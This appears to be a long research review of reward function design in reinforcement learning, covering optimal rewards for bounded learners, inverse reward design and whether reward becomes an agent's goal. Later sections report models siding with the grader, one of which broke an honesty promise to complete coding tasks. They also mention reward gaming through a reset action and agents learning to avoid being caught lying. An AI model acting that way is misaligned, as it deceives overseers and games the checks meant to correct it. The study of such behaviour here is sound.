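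| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random action) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded for eating therefore eats about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moves at random. This follows from the rules of the world. The first worm lies in one corridor, say the top one, and stays there until the bird wanders into it and eats it. By then, the bird has counted worms only at the end of the top corridor, so its model gives that square some chance of holding food and the others none.

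But a new worm never appears where the bird has just eaten. It lies in the middle or the bottom corridor and stays there until the bird finds it. So the bird keeps returning to the one corridor end that is certain to be empty. Each wasted visit lowers its estimate of the chance of finding food there, but never to zero, and a small chance still looks better than none. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food. Unlimited planning doesn't help, because the bird's model of the world is wrong.

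The second term breaks the loop. The longer the bird stays in the top corridor, the more reward it can get by going somewhere else, so it works its way through the corridors in turn, even though its model is as wrong as before. According to Sorg, the weight on neglected actions has to be large because it must both encourage exploration and outweigh the model's false predictions of food. The weight on eating cannot be zero, or the bird would have no particular reason to eat a worm when it reached one.

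Sorg and colleagues also compared the bird that had the best reward with one that could remember which corridors it had checked and plan with that knowledge. Over 200,000 steps, the bird with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, about two thirds of the 0.1153 eaten by the bird with the better memory.

### Varying the limit

If rewards help by making up for an agent's limits, the benefit should depend on how severe those limits are. Sorg and colleagues tested this with the bird that sees the worm but plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. They searched for the best weights on the same two terms at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then measured the results in new runs of 200,000 steps.

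At depth 0, the bird acts at random without planning, so no reward can affect it. At depth 8 or more, it can see food from anywhere, and the objective is already the best reward. Between these depths, the reward found by search always did at least as well as the objective and often much better. At some depths, it improved performance as much as two or more extra steps of planning would. This is the clearest support for the conjecture, because only the planning depth changes between tests and the benefit disappears at both ends. Sorg and colleagues suggest that other limits on learners may follow the same pattern, with the largest benefit for learners that are neither very weak nor very strong.

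In the Dark Room, the bird cannot tell the two dark squares apart. The worm alternates between the top-right and bottom-right corners, and the short way between them leads through these squares. One move in ten goes in a random direction. When the bird's reward is the objective, it keeps entering the dark squares and coming out on the side where it went in, because it wrongly predicts from its tallies that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

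The searched reward added two terms. One is a small bonus for actions the bird has seldom tried, without which it would never build a model. The other measures how wrong the model is at each place by averaging its signed errors over time. Suppose an outcome occurs half the time and the model predicts it with probability one half. The error is +0.5 when the outcome happens and −0.5 when it does not, so the average is near zero. The measure therefore stays low in places that are merely random and rises only where the predictions are systematically off. A bonus based on plain prediction error does not distinguish between the two, so an agent that receives one can get stuck watching a television that shows random static.

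The best weights were 0.267 on eating, 0.047 on seldom-tried actions and −0.963 on model error. This reward strongly punishes the bird for going where its model fails, whereas a curiosity bonus would reward it for going there. The bird learned to take the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 when the objective was its reward and 0.0044 when it acted at random. Its result was close to 0.0903, the most any agent could achieve while avoiding the dark squares. The 2010 paper's table labels 0.0903 optimal, but Sorg's dissertation explains that it is only a lower bound on the optimum, since a bird that could keep track of its position would probably go straight through.

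The people who tested the idea in these worlds had built all of them themselves. The acrobot, a two-jointed arm that must swing its tip above a line, is a standard test from a textbook. The objective was to finish 50 episodes in as few steps as possible, so the usual reward is −1 per step. Sorg and colleagues allowed the reward to include the height *h* of the tip, on a scale from −1 to 1 with the line at 0.5. The best reward they found was about −0.1 + *h*, however many bins the learner divided each angle and speed into. It helped at every resolution except the coarsest, two bins, where the learner could not use the information about height.

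This reward may suit only a weak learner. The learner did not discount future reward, and an episode ends when the tip crosses the line. A learner that could keep the tip at an average height above 0.1 without ever crossing would collect reward forever and have no reason to finish. The car in Lidayan and colleagues' experiment learned to avoid the exit for much the same reason. The arm's physics may not allow such a policy, and the acrobot's learners evidently did not find one, so the reward served them well.

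### When the best reward reverses the objective

In the examples so far, the reward adds something to the objective. Sorg's fishing world shows that the reward can also contradict the objective. In that world, a worm is worth 0.04 and a fish 1.0, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

An agent that lives for 12,000 to 25,000 steps has time to learn to fish but not enough time to profit from it. The best reward for that lifespan makes eating worms very attractive and heavily punishes eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favors eating fish and punishes eating worms, which the agent uses as bait.

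To make the comparison fair, Sorg also looked for the best constant to add to all three of the objective's values at each length of life. With that reward, the agent took up fishing only in lives of 40,000 steps or more. Even then, the agent earned about 450 more points with the searched reward, the equivalent of 450 fish.

The best reward may therefore contradict the designer's preferences rather than state them more helpfully. A designer who would give up 24 worms for one fish may still do best to reward the agent more for a worm than for a fish, because this particular agent has no time to do better.

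### Fitness and drives

Singh and colleagues first presented the idea as a theory about animals, with fitness as the objective and inborn pleasures and pains as the reward. Evolution does the outer search over many generations, and learning does the inner search within one lifetime.

The theory is meant to explain curiosity and play. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to do so. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. An older theory held that animals learn to like these activities because they have led to food in the past. But children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned any such connection. The chance to explore also keeps motivating animals when nothing renews a connection with food, whereas learned rewards lose their effect. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution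 made exploration rewarding in itself, just as the outer search made opening boxes rewarding. They see only a difference of degree between play and sex, since even sex only predicts reproductive success.

Economists had reached a similar conclusion using a model of evolution. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, asked why people care about anything other than having descendants. In their model, an animal can eat some food or leave it. It will reproduce with probability *p* if it eats and *q* if it does not. It receives a noisy signal about each probability and uses the same built-in rule to turn both signals into estimates. Evolution can also give it a taste for eating, worth *y* on a scale where reproducing is worth 1. The animal eats if *y* plus its estimate of *p* is greater than its estimate of *q*.

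They prove that the best *y*, the animal's extra taste for the food, is zero if and only if the animal is right, on average, in the cases where it thinks the two choices are equally good. Otherwise, some taste or distaste for the food does better. Only these close decisions matter, because a small change in taste doesn't alter any others. In one example, an animal overrates eating on average but should still have an extra taste for the food, because it underrates eating when the decision is close.

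Another of their examples can be worked out in full. Let *p* vary evenly between 0 and 1, and let the animal observe it exactly. Let *q* always be 1/3, but let the animal's signal about it be pure noise between 0 and 1, which it takes at face value. If the animal cares only about reproducing, it succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste for eating is 1/3, which raises its success to about 52.5%. An animal that knew *q* would reach 55.6%. As with the bird that could not see its worm, changing the goal recovers part of the success lost to missing knowledge.

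The evolutionary argument applies only partly to machines. An animal that wanted only descendants would have to know what leads to them, and it has far too few offspring to find out by trial and error. Evolution could not easily supply that knowledge, whereas a designer can write the objective into a program in one line. The parallel holds only to the extent that the program has as little information about its world as the animal does, which is often the case at the start of training but less often at the end.

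### How much the evidence supports

The comparison between the best reward and the objective seems biased, since the objective is itself a candidate and the best candidate cannot do worse. Sorg presents this as a guarantee. A finding of "no worse" is therefore uninformative, and the evidence is the size of the gap and where it disappears. The guarantee covers only the true best reward in the worlds the designer had in mind. A real search relies on estimates, so the winner among 54,000 candidates may have been partly lucky. Luck is unlikely to explain the planning-depth results, though, because Sorg and colleagues measured the chosen rewards again in much longer runs. It is also very unlikely to explain a difference between 1 worm and 409.

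A more serious worry is that the worlds are tiny. Most are grids of nine or thirty-six squares, built to expose a particular weakness. Singh and colleagues chose the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would work better than waiting. We can use results from such worlds to prove that an effect exists, but not to estimate how common it is.

Later evidence from larger problems includes Sorg's dissertation experiments with Othello, a board game with about 10²⁸ positions, played against a fixed opponent. Sorg compared searched rewards with an evaluation function, which grades the positions where the agent's lookahead stops. The dissertation shows that such a function is equivalent to potential-based shaping. The searched rewards did better for several kinds of planner. They can grade the steps of a plan as well as its end, which helps when the planner's estimates along the way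 are unreliable.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) repeats the argument that all practical agents are limited. It says that the original exhaustive search does not scale, and replaces it with a method that adjusts the reward while the agent learns. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes work by Jaderberg and colleagues that evolved rewards from the points scored in a game. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) restates the problem for a learner that faces many episodes of tasks drawn from a range over its lifetime, which is close to the 2009 version. The idea is clearly no longer confined to grid worlds, though whether the gains justify the search in larger problems is a separate question.

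The search also relied heavily on human help. In the hidden-worm experiment, it chose only the balance between two terms. People had supplied the important idea, a reward for neglected actions, because they knew the bird would get stuck. They also gave the Dark Room bird a measure of model error because they had built a room that its model could not represent. Sorg acknowledges this and recommends that designers study an agent's limits and then choose terms to offset them. The terms are general, since any agent can keep count of its neglected actions, and rewards tuned for the Dark Room also worked in a related world with a strong wind. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 made no difference there, so the terms contributed more to the bird's success than the tuning did. In the world with food and water, however, only a narrow range of thirst penalties worked well.

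Sutton and Barto's standard textbook warns designers not to put this kind of knowledge into the reward, which should specify what the agent is to achieve, not how. Singh and colleagues still consider this good advice for anyone who writes rewards by intuition, but they argue that good rewards containing such knowledge exist and that finding them takes an extensive search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) still gives a reason for caution. It searches for twelve numbers in a reward modelled on how the body keeps itself in balance, and it reports that agents in an earlier study had gamed a reward of this kind through a reset action.

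Sorg takes the point about "what" and "how" to its limit. Suppose the reward is 0 for the action the designer would choose in each state and −1 for every other action. An agent that looks one step ahead will do what the designer would, even if it understands nothing about its world. A reward can therefore specify a goal, a complete set of instructions, or anything in between. This makes the approach very general but success harder to interpret, because the closer a reward comes to a set of instructions, the more of the success is due to whoever worked them out rather than to the agent's learning.

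Removing the limit instead would usually work better in these worlds. A bird that looks eight steps ahead needs no special reward, and one that remembers where it has been eats 50% more than one with the best reward. Proponents reply that removing limits has drawbacks too, since a bird that tracks every corridor it has checked must plan over a much larger set of states. For the acrobot, Sorg and colleagues found that, from many starting resolutions, improving the reward was better than continuing to adjust the resolution.

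Samuelson and Swinkels make the same case for animals. A slightly stronger taste for carrots can easily arise in some individuals and spread if they do well. An understanding of vitamin A and everything it affects would be vastly harder to evolve, and brains use a lot of energy. They also show that a better rule for forming estimates would not generally solve the problem if the animal must use the same rule in many different situations. Their argument is convincing for evolution, which cannot freely redesign a brain. Engineers have more freedom, and Sorg's dissertation leaves open whether the computation used on the reward would have helped more if used on the agent.

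## The view that a reward is evidence or a teaching signal, not a goal

Both views so far assume that an agent will pursue whatever reward its designer gives it. Some researchers reject that assumption. One proposal is that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Another is that reward changes a learner's behaviour during training but need not become the learner's goal.

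### Interpreting a reward in context

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret its reward by considering why the designer chose it. People interpret speech in the same way. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The paper takes the reward design problem from Singh and colleagues, but they study a limited learner with a designer who chooses well, while it studies a fallible designer, who writes a reward that works in the situations they thought of and may fail elsewhere.

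In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes and tests a reward for those terrains. When the robot later encounters lava, which the reward does not penalize, it will drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

The reward for a path ξ is a weighted sum of its features φ(ξ), such as the number of steps and of grass squares. Alice's written reward has weights w̃, her true objective has weights w\*, and M̃ is the world she had in mind when she wrote the reward. The robot assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in that world, judged by her true objective:

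$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here π is the robot's behaviour as Alice predicts it, and β is how good a designer the robot assumes she is. If β is zero, the robot assumes she picks rewards at random.

Bayes' rule turns this around. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that Alice's reward produces in her training world. The probability that her objective is w, given the reward she wrote, is then

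$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

P(w) is the robot's prior probability that w is the true objective. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, which stops the robot from favouring objectives that would give any behaviour a high score. Computing this sum exactly requires solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one version, the robot computes how it would behave in the training world under Alice's reward, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert.

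Alice's training world contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the weight on lava affects neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction. An objective that penalizes lava heavily explains her reward as well as one that ignores it. The robot is therefore as uncertain about lava as it was before it read the reward.

### Planning for the worst

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose each step costs 1 point, the short way to the target takes four steps and crosses one lava square, and the way round takes eight. The robot considers three objectives equally likely:

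| Possible objective | Through the lava | Round the lava |
|---|---|---|
| Lava makes no difference | −4 | −8 |
| Lava costs 10 | −14 | −8 |
| Lava earns 10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average drives through the lava, just as if it had taken the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of objectives from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the least favourable one:

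$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

In a preliminary comparison, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole path. A small sample of objectives may not contain one that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain. The rule also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature never changes an ordinary plan but can change a worst-case one. The average features of the training behaviour worked best as the reference point.

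"Inverse Reward Design" tested this on random grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, and it reliably avoided the lava. In another version, two sensors agreed during training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot went to the square that both sensors identified as the target.

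The harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer had fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain. The cautious robot still mostly avoided the lava. It did worse when the designer trained a classifier to label the terrain and then rewarded the labels, because the behaviour the robot reasoned from now depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the raw numbers.

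This is good evidence that the inference can work, but the robot's caution makes it avoid anything unfamiliar, even good things such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adapts the method for designers who revise their rewards by trial and error. The robot's candidate objectives must also include one close to the true objective, and the experiments assumed that designers make random mistakes rather than systematic ones.

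### A teaching aid taken for a wish

The robot in these experiments also assumes that Alice expected it to plan almost perfectly, an assumption that matters more when a designer has fitted the reward to a weak learner. For example, the best reward for the bird that sees its worm only when standing on it was mostly for actions it had not taken recently. If a robot read this reward and assumed it was written for a near-perfect planner, it would misunderstand the designer. Such a planner would eat at least as many worms if its reward were simply for worms, so a designer who wanted worms would have had no reason to write anything else. The robot would therefore conclude that the designer probably values variety for its own sake, when the reward for variety was only meant to help the bird get worms.

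With a correct model of the bird, the same inference leads the robot to a very different conclusion about the designer. The bird ate about 408 more worms per life with the odd reward than with the plain one. If β is 0.01, a designer who wants worms is e^(0.01 × 408), or about 59, times as likely to write the odd reward as the plain one.

However, knowing the learner's limits does not always reveal the objective. In Sorg's fishing world, the best reward for some lifespans heavily punishes eating fish, although the designer values one fish as much as 25 worms. A designer who disliked fish would also punish eating them, so a robot that knew the learner's limits could conclude only that this reward is poor evidence about the value of fish. That conclusion is still useful, because a robot with time to fish would know to ask the designer whether fish are worth eating.

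It's also hard to see how the weak learner itself could reason this way. The bird returns to the empty corridor because it doesn't know its model is wrong. A bird that understood its error well enough to explain its reward could probably correct the error and do without the reward. The inference seems better suited to a stronger agent that inherits a weaker one's reward.

De Font-Reaulx (2026) applies a similar idea to natural minds in *Evidentialism about Reward*, treating a reward signal as evidence of value, just as light on the retina is evidence of distance. A standard learning rule can still find the right values if each signal is correct on average, but it fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example when sweetness is used as a sign that food is healthy. A bonus that offsets a learner's weakness is usually wrong on average by design. Potential-based shaping is a partial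 exception, since its errors cancel along a path.

### What people mean by a treat

People who give rewards by hand often seem to intend them as comments on the learner's behavior. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Participants watched single steps and responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats. The experimenters added up each person's responses around a six-step loop that never entered the house. The total was positive for 36 of the 39, so a dog that maximized treats could circle forever, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist.

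The pattern weakened when people trained one dog over eight simulated days, but 24 of the 37 still gave the loop a positive total on the last day. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found the same strong bias in later experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, in which people also taught learning algorithms interactively. These teachers seem to expect a learner that works out which behaviour would explain their feedback, then adopts that behaviour.

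But assuming that a person is teaching can also mislead a robot. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that watches someone walk home and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who is trying to teach would walk on the grass to show this. A robot that expects teaching will therefore treat someone's staying on the pavement as strong evidence that the grass is forbidden, when the person may just have happened to go that way.

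They prove that this mistake is worse than the opposite one. Let H₀ be a person who simply pursues the objective and R₀ the robot that responds best to that person. Let H₁ be a person who adapts to R₀ in order to teach it, and R₁ the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff they share, then

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

Each inequality follows directly from the definitions. The first shows the harm in looking for a lesson nobody intended. The middle one restates the case for fitting rewards to learners, since a person who adapts to a literal-minded robot does no worse than one who doesn't.

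Milli and Dragan tested the ranking with demonstrations from 60 people. The robot that did not expect teaching did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The robot that expected teaching did no better when it estimated how much each person was teaching. These results concern demonstrations rather than written rewards, and the ranking does not cover situations the person never considered, like the lava. Even so, a robot should probably not assume that an odd reward is a teaching aid unless the designer says so.

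### What reward does to a policy

Inverse reward design needs an agent that has access to its reward function and can reason about it. A language model in training usually has no such access. In a simple policy gradient method, the model's parameters θ change after each action by an amount proportional to

$$(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where G is the return and b is a baseline, such as the average return of other attempts. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely. Reward sets the size and sign of the change, but it is not an input to the policy, which could earn a high return without containing any representation of reward.

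Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concludes that the role of reward is to strengthen some of the computations that produce behaviour, so it should not be thought of as a measure of how good an outcome is. Turner also concludes that agents trained with reward will probably not come to value it above all else. By this Turner means that, if they had to choose between completing the task and getting the reward, they would not reliably choose the reward.

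Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are mostly about trash. If the robot comes to care about trash and later learns what the button does, it has a reason to avoid pressing the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons and leave the trash where it is.

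Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, as Singh and colleagues also stress, and produced animals that want food and company. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy don't prove otherwise, because they require the agent to try everything, and a real agent can avoid trying things that would change what it wants.

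The claim doesn't apply to every learning agent. Sorg's bird calculates which actions will bring the most reward and takes them, so reward is its target. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Some critics may find even that too broad. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms.

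### Models that side with the grader

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the most serious objection in a reply to Turner's essay. He argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the first policy. Limited exploration would prevent this, he added, only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering what the rater will like. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, answered that a small advantage in reward need not determine which policy the system learns, because other features of training also favour some policies over others.

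A model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the intended task behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell them apart by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one behaviour and the developer or users prefer another, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. When the researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it identified that party correctly.

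They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to break an explicit promise of honesty to complete a coding task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model's preference for the grader also rose during training across 14 coding evaluations that used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its preferences changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

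This is a serious problem for anyone who expected reward to have no effect on what a model pursues. It doesn't quite refute Turner, because Højmark and colleagues count as reward-seeking any model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, including one that seeks approval for some further purpose. They did not test whether the model would choose reward over finishing the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Turner had also said that starting from a pretrained language model might change his conclusions, but he had not analysed that case. Such a model has already learned about rewards and graders from its pretraining text, so reinforcement learning can strengthen those ideas from the start, whereas the trash robot would first have to discover the button.

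The distinction may matter less to a designer than the fact that the late version followed the grader over its developer. But the results come from coding tasks and one training run, and the invented documents may have affected the model in other ways.

### Designing rewards for the motives they produce

If reward shapes motives, a designer could choose it for the motives it will produce. In *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes (2025) argues that hardly anyone studies how to do this, noting that reinforcement learning textbooks spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and hundreds of pages on how to maximize it. Yet the choice of reward matters, since reversing one sign in a board game's reward produces a program that is very good at losing.

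In *Reward Function Design: a starter pack* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes the reward from the motives it instils. The reward is a piece of code, while designers usually describe the motives they want in ordinary language. A learned value function, which the agent uses to judge its plans, sits between the two. For example, a person may refuse an addictive drug because their learned values reject the plan to take it, even though their brain's reward function would score the drug highly.

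Byrnes is especially worried about rewards that depend only on outward behaviour. A penalty for lying works only when the grader detects the lie, so it also penalizes getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid that. The alternative is a reward that depends partly on what happens inside the learner. Curiosity bonuses already do this, as does the Dark Room bird's penalty for model error. Byrnes thinks human compassion works similarly. The brain learns to recognize other people's feelings when those people are present, and this learned detector then triggers rewards and punishments when we only think about someone. Because the detector stops updating when nobody is there, people don't gradually learn that harm to an absent friend is harmless.

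This view is more a research programme than a method. Byrnes describes a dilemma with no good solution so far. If training fits the agent's motives too closely to the reward, the agent exploits the reward's errors. If training stops early, the motives depend on the order of the agent's experiences and may extend to new cases in unexpected ways, which is one source of goal misgeneralization. In the discussion of Turner's essay, Byrnes also says it is hard to predict whether an agent rewarded early on for completing a task will come to want the task, the reward or both. In a later post, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes still describes writing code that would lead to good social motives as an unsolved problem.

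### Agreements and disagreements with the other views

Like those who think the reward should state the objective, proponents of inverse reward design want the agent to maximize the objective and regard any gap between it and the reward as the designer's mistake. But they expect such mistakes, so they would rather have an agent that doubts its reward than one that optimizes it faithfully.

They also agree with Singh and Sorg that a written reward can understandably differ from the objective, but they explain the difference by the designer's limits rather than the learner's. Combining the two approaches is therefore risky. A designer who fits a reward to a weak learner and later gives that reward to an agent that infers objectives should record which terms were teaching aids and what weakness each one addressed.

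Turner and Byrnes are closer to the researchers who fit rewards to learners, because they too judge a reward by its effect on a particular learner. Singh and Sorg measure that effect by how well the learner scores on the objective in the environments the designer expects. Turner and Byrnes want to know what motives produce the score, since two agents with equal scores may behave differently in other environments. Byrnes adds that even an excellent search over candidate rewards is useless if every candidate leads to bad motives.

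Turner and Byrnes reject the view that the reward should state the objective, arguing that writing the objective into the reward does not put it into the learner. Ng and colleagues' theorem identifies changes to the reward that leave the best policy the same, but it does not explain why a trained agent follows a policy. Christiano objects that a model that does learn to pursue reward will also pursue any term the designer added to help it learn. With such a model, a reward that differs from the objective is much more dangerous than it was with the bird.

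## What it costs to find a better reward, and models that search for one

The agent that learned to open boxes before there was any food got its reward from a search through 54,000 candidates, and nobody counted the work of that search when judging the agent's performance. Finding a better reward can take more work than the improvement is worth.

### A training run for every candidate

A designer can't tell from the text of a reward function how well an agent will do after training on it. The designer wants to know F(A(R)), where R is the candidate reward, A is the whole training process and F is the task score. No formula gives this value, so the designer has to put R into the simulator, train an agent from scratch and measure the result. That result holds only for that training process, since a reward that works with one algorithm may fail with another.

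*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) reports how long it took to train and score one candidate reward on ten tasks in which two simulated robot hands close doors, stack blocks or throw objects to each other. The average ranged from 23 minutes to 2 hours 14 minutes depending on the task, and was about an hour overall. At that rate, trying 54,000 candidates one after another would take about six years.

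People who write rewards by hand also need trial runs. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their final rewards were not the best possible.

### Charging the search to the agent

Bratman and colleagues put the cost of the search into the comparison. They use "weak mitigation" for the earlier finding that some reward serves a given learner better than the objective does. "Strong mitigation" means that a designer with a fixed computing budget does better by spending part of it on finding a reward than by spending all of it on behaviour:

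$$\max_{\theta:\ \text{cost}(C,\theta)\,\le\,\tau} \mathbb{E}\left[U_O \mid C,\theta\right] \;>\; \max_{\theta:\ \text{cost}(\theta)\,\le\,\tau} \mathbb{E}\left[U_O \mid \theta\right]$$

Here τ is the computing time allowed per decision, and θ is settings such as planning depth. C is a second program inside the agent that searches for a better reward while the agent acts. C uses some of that time, so the agent on the left usually cannot plan as deeply as the one on the right.

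Their first test used a fifteen-square world similar to the bird's. A meal worth 1 sat at the end of one corridor and moved to another corridor when the agent ate it. Every corridor end also had an endless supply of food worth 0.01. The reward was the objective plus three weighted terms, for places not visited recently, actions seldom tried and distance from the big meal. One version of C chose among 125 combinations of weights and kept each for a while before judging it, because a reward takes time to have an effect. Another version adjusted the weights continuously.

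When the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, it earned more over 20,000 steps if it spent some of that time searching for a better reward. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and when it planned 11 steps ahead, it acted optimally with the objective as its reward. In Othello, searching for a reward nearly doubled the time per move at the largest planning settings. But an agent that searched for a reward and planned less still beat an ordinary agent that used the same amount of time.

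So when computation is scarce, a better reward can still help after counting the computation used to find it. But the search took unusually little computation in these experiments because the agents were planners. A new reward changed their behaviour at the next decision, so C could evaluate it without retraining anything. In a taxi task, C learned to pick a different reward for each situation. This helped a great deal when the agent had a correct model of the town, but not when it had to learn the model, perhaps because the agent kept changing while C was learning about it.

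People had also chosen the reward's terms. One of them, distance from the big meal, is a strong hint, which the ordinary planner did not receive. But the hint can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage also appeared in a larger world where a measure of model error replaced the distance.

### Adjusting the reward during training

A learner that improves by practice needs many updates before a new reward shows its effect. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* avoids separate training runs by changing the reward and the policy together. A network with parameters η computes a bonus. The algorithm first changes the policy's parameters from θ to θ′ to raise the sum of game score and bonus. It then works out how a small change in η would have altered θ′, and whether that would have raised the game score J by itself:

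$$\nabla_\eta J = \nabla_{\theta'} J \cdot \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

This method adjusts the bonuses during one long training run instead of using thousands of runs. For example, if a bonus for jumping has just made jumps more likely, and jumps led to points in the recorded play, the method raises the bonus.

The learned bonus improved the average score on all fifteen Atari games, by more than 10% on nine of them. But the experimenters tried up to 24 combinations of two extra settings for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary learner had a single configuration, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning. The tests with simulated robots are more convincing because the settings stayed the same throughout. In those tests, the task reward arrived only every 20 steps, and the learned bonus helped four of the five robots and hurt the fifth. Learners that received only the bonus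 did about as well on three robots as learners that received both the bonus and the task reward, and did better on one.

This method looks only one update ahead, so it misses a bonus whose benefit appears a thousand updates later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* trains a single reward over many lifetimes, each of which starts with a new, untrained learner. Tracing every update in a lifetime would take too much computation, so the method traces a limited number and estimates the return from the rest. In one of the paper's worlds, the agent must fetch a worthless key before it can open any of three boxes. Agents trained on the objective never learned to open a box, while agents trained on the learned reward explored almost as well as a strategy designed by hand.

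Running many lifetimes to find a reward takes a lot of computation, but as Bratman and colleagues point out, a designer who keeps using the reward can spread that computation over many uses. The learned reward successfully trained new agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed. It also trained Q-learners, although the search had used a different algorithm. A designer could also keep the learned behaviour instead of the reward. A network that carried over its knowledge of how to act did better than the learned reward when the controls stayed the same, but did badly when they were reversed. Reusing the reward is therefore useful mainly when the next learner differs from the last.

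Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, consider only where training ends. They assume that the learner settles on a policy at which its average update, Δ, is zero. A slight change to the reward makes Δ nonzero, and the policy must then shift until Δ is zero again. The size of the shift is

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\eta} = -\left(\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial \eta}$$

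This requires no record of the path the learner took, and with some approximations the computing resources needed grow only in proportion to the number of parameters. The assumption that the learner settles is a strong one, because a bounded learner may never do so.

They used the method to decide how far to trust a designer's hint. The reward combines the objective, the hint and a learned term, and the outer search adjusts the weights to raise the objective. In a pole-balancing task, they tried a hint that rewarded the moves of a known bad policy. Learners that received the objective plus this hint scored 9, and learners with adjusted weights scored 475. With a good hint, the scores were 499 and 487, so adjusting the weights lowered the score only slightly.

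Gupta and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the average policy gradient update and can make individual updates noisier. Shaping rewards that cancel out therefore don't help a plain policy gradient learner on average, which is a good reason to search among those that don't cancel out.

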